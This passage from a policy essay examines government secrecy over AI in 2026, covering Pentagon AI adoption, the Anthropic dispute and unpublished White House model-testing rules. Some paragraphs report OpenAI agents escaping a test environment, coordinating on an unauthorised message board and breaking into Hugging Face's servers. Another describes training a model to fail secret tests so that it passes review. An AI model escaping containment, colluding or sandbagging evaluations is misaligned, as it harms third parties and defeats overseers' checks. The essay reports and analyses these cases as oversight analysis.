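Swire also predicted that government agencies would hide more about computer security than is good for society, because they have no competitors to punish them for it. The NSA gathered intelligence with EternalBlue, while hospitals and companies paid for most of the damage.

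### Software flaws in the age of AI

AI has made it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because other people are more likely to find it. In April 2026 a researcher reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that an Anthropic model found 90 critical flaws in a single Microsoft product the same month. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, in *After the Flood* (2026), argue that the American review process has to change as a result.

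Disclosure has become harder too. In August 2026 researchers using an OpenAI model found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and privately told its developers, who spent two months on a fix. Amazon still detected an attempted attack four days before the announcement, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. This time the NSA did warn the public, telling organisations to take their websites offline if they could not fix them at once. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* reports that a week later the United States had patched just over a quarter of its exposed services and China 4 per cent. The White House had ordered a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws in June 2026, partly to speed up patching, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

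### Do the same reasons apply to AI models and pathogens?

Swire's conditions fit the safeguards on a public AI model fairly well. Users can easily and repeatedly try to get around the safeguards, and share what works. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, without waiting for hospitals to install an update. Outside researchers could help find weaknesses, but Hall and colleagues report that many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the necessary tests.

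The comparison is weaker in other ways. A programmer can often fix a flaw in Windows by changing a few lines of code, whereas a weakness in an AI model may come from its training and have no clean fix. A company that has published a model cannot recall the copies. Publishing a whole model also differs from reporting a flaw in one, because it gives attackers all the model's capabilities, possibly with no patch to protect against them.

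Pathogens fit Swire's conditions worst. Billions of people may be vulnerable to the same new germ, but nobody can send them a fix the way a company sends out a software update. An attacker would probably get few attempts and might not learn why one failed, so secrecy about a dangerous technique could last longer than secrecy about software. Outside scientists can develop vaccines and drugs, but these may take years, as the smallpox drug did after the mousepox paper. A policy of telling the maker and publishing a few months later would leave people exposed for most of those years.

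The case for secrecy is much weaker once a germ has escaped and doctors already have a treatment, as they did in Sverdlovsk.

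## The Pentagon's wartime approach to AI in 2026

When American agencies disagree about whether to reveal a software flaw, they weigh their competing interests, or "equities", under published rules. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders received a blunter instruction to approach risk trade-offs, "equities" and other subjective questions about AI "as if we were at war".

The instruction came from Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense under the title of secretary of war. President Trump revived the name "Department of War" by executive order in September 2025, though the legal name is still the Department of Defense. Hegseth's six-page memorandum of 9 January, Department of War (2026), is an unusually plain official statement of war footing. He signed it before the war with Iran began.

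### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future, and wanted the department to run it on "a wartime footing". He started seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another would give commercial AI models to all three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. A classified annex listed more projects to speed up, so the public cannot tell the policy's full scope.

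Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refused a request for data had to justify the refusal within seven days, but Hegseth did not ask the board to publish or justify its waivers.

He claimed that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The claim may well be right for a model that drafts supply requests but wrong for one that helps choose targets, and he did not distinguish between them.

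The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Taken literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, which could make tests faster or even better. But the word "other" suggests that he counted testing itself among the policies that inhibit experimentation and fielding. A few days later he told an audience at SpaceX in Texas that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

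### Which rules survive

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, and a secretary's memorandum cannot override the Constitution or the laws of war. Hegseth said in Texas that the department would use AI securely and within the law. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days, which would let the department use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's terms.

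But many military safeguards are not laws. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is a department policy. On paper the board could waive it, though there is no public sign that it has. Federal law requires realistic testing of major weapons before full production, but a licence for a commercial AI model probably doesn't count as a major weapon.

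In 2025, before the memorandum, the department had also halved the office that oversees operational testing. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the cut as a signal to adopt AI without the checks that had existed since the 1980s, according to the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

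### How fast the models arrived

The 30-day target was hard to meet, at least for unclassified work. In Texas, Hegseth announced that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the department's AI website, GenAI.mil, later that month. Grok arrived on 31 August, the same day as a military version of ChatGPT, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) notes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

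Some ordinary review therefore continued under the wartime approach. But security testing mainly checks whether an intruder could get in or data could get out, so a model can pass and still give a commander bad advice.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), hundreds of Google employees had just urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, because harmful uses might occur without their knowledge.

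The employees had identified a safety problem as well as a moral one. Operators of classified AI may see failures that the designers never hear about, the reverse of Chernobyl, where the designers knew about a flaw that they had not properly explained to the operators. Company engineers with clearance can report back some of what they learn about the AI failures, but most of the people who build and study the models have no clearance.

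In March, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed an MIT Technology Review report on the plan. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents but did not learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a secure data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would rarely see it. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun.

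Such training could conflict with compartmentation, because a model trained on thousands of documents might repeat part of one to a user not cleared to read it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, Anthropic was the military's main supplier of classified AI, with its model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top secret work. Its terms allowed military uses including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

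In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

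Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws.

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

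On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it can change what the military's software will do, whatever its intentions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress never meant the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length.

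On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

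The department had allowed 180 days, until 2 September, for removing Anthropic's products. About a week after that deadline, Michael said that roughly 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). During those months, the military used Claude in the war with Iran. Replacing software takes time, but the continued use makes it harder to believe that officials thought Claude might fail them at any moment.

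One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its product can discover a breach only by asking, and other suppliers will have a good reason not to ask if doing so counts as evidence of disloyalty.

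Seventeen former national security officials similarly warned the appeals court in October that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The agreements of 1 May are some evidence against this. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with one of the agreements, it called for human oversight when AI acts autonomously. OpenAI has said that the military won't use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Lawyers doubt that such promises mean much unless the contract contains explicit exceptions, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first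 fighting force"*. The public has seen few of the contracts.

### What the contract records revealed

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They concern contracts worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and that these prototypes became the basis of the tools on classified networks.

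The contracts also included plans for the companies to forecast the dangers of their own future products. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Asking the companies is sensible because they know their models best, but the conflict becomes serious if nobody else checks their answers.

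Another document contained a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse an instruction. OpenAI said the department had asked for this wording in an early draft, but that OpenAI had rejected it and the department had agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer initially confirmed that this one was final. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). It remains disputed whether the clause was ever in force.

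There are good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and military planners routinely have to ask about weapons. But a refusal is one of the few safeguards that can work inside a secret system, where no outsider will see the conversation, so a department that removes it needs stronger checks elsewhere.

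The records came out 14 months after the companies signed the original contracts. OpenAI and the government had signed a document about the expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before the public break with Anthropic. Congress and the public could have used the information while they were arguing about what limits a supplier should set. An enemy would probably have gained little from learning that the Pentagon disliked refusals. The terms on which a government may use a model are much closer to policy than to a weapon's design, so the case for hiding them is weak.

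The advice behind future decisions may be just as hard to see. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on emerging military technology. Its leaders include Musk, whose company SpaceX has one of the classified AI agreements, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued for access to its meetings and records. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the government to preserve the records. She has not ruled on whether the panel must open its meetings.

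### The case for speed

The department's strongest argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of software that missions depend on. The department also feared that soldiers could die if a model refused instructions during an operation, a concern the appeals court found reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

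This is a good reason to choose a different supplier. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Lin agreed that the department could buy from whomever it liked. But the argument is a much weaker defence of the designation, which also kept other contractors from using Claude in their military work.

Slow procedure also has drawbacks. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. Military Times reported that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write the orders for a large exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. But both examples are office work, in which somebody can usually correct a mistake before it hurts anyone.

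Secrecy causes some of the delay. In an October memorandum, the Pentagon called its own classification procedures a "dysfunction" that endangered its mission, and announced a trial of AI to manage them (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Hegseth's January orders had already pushed officials to share more data with cleared users. Kantrowitz would have recognised the complaint, but sharing secrets more freely among cleared people still excludes the outside critics he most wanted to hear from.

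It is hard to assess the argument that the Pentagon must move quickly because its rivals are doing so. Hegseth wrote that the United States should "build on its lead" in military AI, but in the public part of his memorandum he did not name any rival or estimate its progress. In the simpler race models, a team that knows it is well ahead can take more safety precautions. There may be a secret estimate showing that the lead is small. After the missile gap, outsiders have good reason to ask how such an estimate was reached and who stood to gain from it.

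### How safe is safe enough?

Nine months before the memorandum, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argued that talk of an AI arms race was already lowering safety standards. The paper first distinguishes measuring a risk, which engineers can do, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy should be up to the public and its representatives. One common scheme grades protective systems by how often they may fail when needed, from at most one time in 10 for the lowest grade to at most one in 10,000 for the highest. Engineers then have to show that a particular system meets its grade in a particular use.

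Khlaaf and West think AI companies have replaced this with general tests of what a model can do and whether it is "aligned". A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would identify a target. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design instead of certifying vehicles in general. The problem gets worse when companies keep their models secret and the military classifies how it uses them, because independent experts can examine neither.

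Khlaaf and West are too generous to the nuclear age when they present it as a good example of democratic decisions about risk. The Atomic Energy Commission hid human experiments to avoid lawsuits, and people could not deliberate about risks they had never heard of. They also reject average human performance as a safety standard. That is reasonable for a new hazard, but a commander deciding whether to replace a tired analyst with an AI model needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Their main point still stands, because Hegseth's memorandum sets a target in days for fielding a model but no acceptable failure rate.

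Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung similarly complain in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But they are right that he gave no detailed guidance on following the laws of war or on leaving Congress time to oversee the changes.

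In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes a problem that better testing would only partly solve. The first black box is the national security system, whose operations the public cannot see. The second is the AI model, whose reasoning even its users cannot fully follow. An overseer with a clearance can look into the first box and still be unable to learn why a model recommended a strike. Even officials acting in good faith may be unable to explain the recommendation, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

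The Anthropic case shows how the opacity of AI models can work in the government's favour. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and another judge suggested that its unpredictability helped justify treating it as a risk. But the models that replaced Claude are black boxes too, and the Pentagon has put them on the same secret networks.

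### Has the policy hurt anyone?

No public evidence appears to tie a particular death or accident to Hegseth's January memorandum. The military has confirmed that it used AI tools in the war with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Claude was among those tools, but the military had been using it long before the memorandum, so even a proven mistake by the model might be unrelated to it.

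To attribute an error to the policy, an investigator would have to show that an AI model contributed to it, that the person checking the model's work missed it, and that the department had skipped or shortened a test that would have caught it. Most of the necessary records are classified, and the department has not published the board's waivers. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe.

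Claims about new weapons have failed this kind of inspection before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors said laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Congressional auditors found that the air campaign had used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed, as Abou-Elias and Hartung recount.

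## The unpublished White House rules for testing AI models

The Pentagon mostly uses AI models that companies also sell to other customers. In June 2026 the White House set up a government review of the most capable new models, known as frontier models, before their makers release them. Haste tends to remove safeguards like this, so in this respect the review was a step away from war footing. But the White House has shown the rules of the review only to a select group of companies.

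### What Trump ordered in June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order is mainly about hacking. Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's computer security policy from the White House. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives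 no reason why the process has to be classified, and it includes no test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous germ.

Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with AI companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing will count as covered. If it will, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer.

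In the same order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the secret rules, the department relied on an export control power it had never used to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

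By 25 June two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. CNBC then reported that both companies would need the government's approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that taking part was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". That may be legally correct, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products in ninety minutes has a strong reason to take part.

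### What is known about the framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official told reporters that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, and people briefed on the meetings described parts of it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it defines a covered model as a closed one (the maker does not publish the model itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials,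 rather than a single agency, would take part in the review.

The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, so the government has no agreed way of reviewing the releases that are hardest to undo. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That is sensible for testing what customers will get, but some accidents happen earlier. In July, for example, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

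Outsiders do not know who the trusted partners are. In August it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be one, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to reveal that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

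### Why the government's testers stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, was the main government body that tested AI models before release, and it published its findings. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put Trump's order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story available from the Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter.

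The White House gave the newspaper no public reason for the halt. A spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more control over testing. They had thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The timing supports the explanation that officials wanted a pause during the changeover, but that doesn't explain why the pause continued after they finished the framework.

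The centre had still not resumed publishing by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación. Congress had been asking why since August. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but without published reports outsiders would find it hard to notice a softened finding.

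CAISI continued to test models in private. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, but their work had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests showed a danger that justified taking two products away from customers worldwide, or whether officials acted against the advice of their own experts.

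### The request to keep models from Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests new models before release, with the companies' agreement. In September 2026 Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

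Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The American explanation is reasonable for a short delay. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked, and each extra organisation with a copy or access adds some risk. But the British testers had a better public record than the American ones. In the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to CAISI. In 1946, Congress shut British scientists out of American nuclear work, although they had corrected a serious American error during the war. A long delay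 in 2026 would have excluded Britain's experts at a time when the American testers could not publish.

The White House reversed the decision within weeks, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). American and company spokespeople did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* in The Business Times. The public learned about both the request and its reversal from journalists, as it had with the halt to CAISI's reports.

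### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It wanted the text of the framework, its legal basis, and the names of the companies taking part. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The agencies produced no records, and the group sued on 1 September.

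Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to set a deadline of 30 September. The group argued that the information would soon be useless because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months. Congress also had to decide whether to renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, so Congress was deciding whether to support the programme without having seen its terms.

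The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, Cairncross's office said the agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records.

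| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June to September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security, and the government claims in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and here the government relies on the 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Exemption 5 covers communications with the president, internal deliberations and legal advice.

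The reasons for withholding the partners' names are fairly good. Companies often keep customer lists private, and a list of the banks or power companies with early access could help an attacker work out which others lack it.

The reasons for withholding the framework look weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. Exemption 5 normally protects advice that officials give each other before a decision. It seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already gone through with private companies.

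Nobody outside the government has read the draft order, which the government cited as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order and more than two months before officials finished the framework. The agencies may have better legal advice that fell outside the request. If they don't, they built the review with very little written analysis of whether the law allowed it. They also listed no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

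As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply, so no judge is known to have accepted or rejected the government's reasons.

### Should the test questions be secret?

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a strong argument for hiding the test questions but a much weaker one for hiding the results or the rules.

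A developer who knows the questions in advance can cheat. Cheating on an AI test usually means training the model on the answers to raise its score, but a company facing this review might prefer a low score, because a high one brings government attention and perhaps a delay. It could train its model to fail or refuse those particular questions while leaving the rest of its hacking ability intact, and the NSA would then clear a dangerous model. Some questions might also be dangerous to publish, for instance if they involved a working attack on unpatched software.

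Because the questions are secret, outside experts cannot tell whether they measure the right thing. A test built around known attacks could miss a model that invents new ones. The government could reduce this problem by showing the questions to a few independent researchers with security clearances, and by publishing old questions after replacing them. Academic researchers can also build their own tests of the same skills, much as Kantrowitz wanted mathematicians outside the NSA to work on codes.

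### When should results come out?

The case for hiding results depends mostly on timing. If a test shows that a new model can break into a common type of server, publishing the result at once tells criminals what to try and foreign spies which model to steal. A few weeks of secrecy would give defenders time to repair the servers. The senior American official gave a similar reason for testing new models before Britain did.

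The argument weakens once the model is on sale, because anyone can then test it. Secrecy then mainly keeps the result from customers and from hospitals, banks and other possible victims who lack the time or skill to run their own tests. They would benefit from a warning that attackers will soon have a much better tool. Models that only a few partners can use are a harder case, because a published result might reveal abilities that outsiders could not easily discover themselves.

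The NSA has another reason for secrecy, as it did with EternalBlue. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws would be useful for spying, and the agency might not want its targets to know what to expect. The board that reviews secret software flaws would be little help, because it cannot report a model's general skill at hacking to a manufacturer. There is no public evidence that the NSA has hidden a result for this reason, but the order lets the head of an agency with an interest in using the models decide which ones count as covered.

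The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that results should be published after an accident. About six weeks later, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. As Protect Democracy points out, other companies and researchers could use these details to prevent a repeat, but they could not know whether the government's review tested for the same behaviour.

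Companies may publish some of what the government does not. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. These audits could be a useful check, but an auditor who depends on the company for payment and access may find it harder to publish bad news than a government laboratory would, provided the laboratory is free to publish.

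### Who gains from secret rules?

The government has much less reason to hide the rules of the process, such as who reviews a model, how long the review takes, and how a company becomes a trusted partner. A foreign government would gain little from knowing them. Details of how officials store a model might help a thief, and publishing a threshold might help a company stay just below it, but the government could remove those passages and release the rest. Its claim that it cannot release any part of a seven-page framework is hard to believe when Trump's order already made the outline public.

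Secret rules favour the companies that have seen them. The three that commented on the draft could argue for terms that suited them and plan their releases around the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that others worried unbriefed firms might not take part because they knew too little about the review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the framework published.

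The disadvantage for smaller developers may be modest, since the framework reportedly excludes open models and many companies with less advanced systems. It could be more serious for customers. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can use a powerful new model to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get a similar model. A rival bank outside the group cannot find out why officials left it out or how to apply. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners as a favour, but outsiders cannot tell an honest selection from a corrupt one while the names and the criteria are both secret.

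The rules also determine how much power the government claims. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. That knowledge matters more than usual here because Trump's order disclaims any power to license AI models, yet officials have already pushed two companies to withdraw or restrict theirs.

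The government has published rules for this kind of secret work before. Its procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw has been public since 2017, and nobody appears to have shown that publishing it helped an enemy find a flaw.

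## Proposals for a secret government project to build advanced AI

Under the White House's review, private companies still build AI models. Some people want the government to take charge of building the most advanced ones, at guarded sites with staff who hold security clearances. These would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. People usually call this idea a new Manhattan Project, though the phrase does not always imply secrecy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the whole AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

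### Aschenbrenner's plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for such a project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he forecast that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay in private hands and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He presented this mainly as a prediction but also called it "the only sane" option.

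His main reason was the risk of theft. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that research methods needed protection even sooner, because stealing them could help China as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. Thousands of people at AI companies knew the most important secrets, and the companies did hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at the lowest of five levels. One security expert estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made this its top priority.

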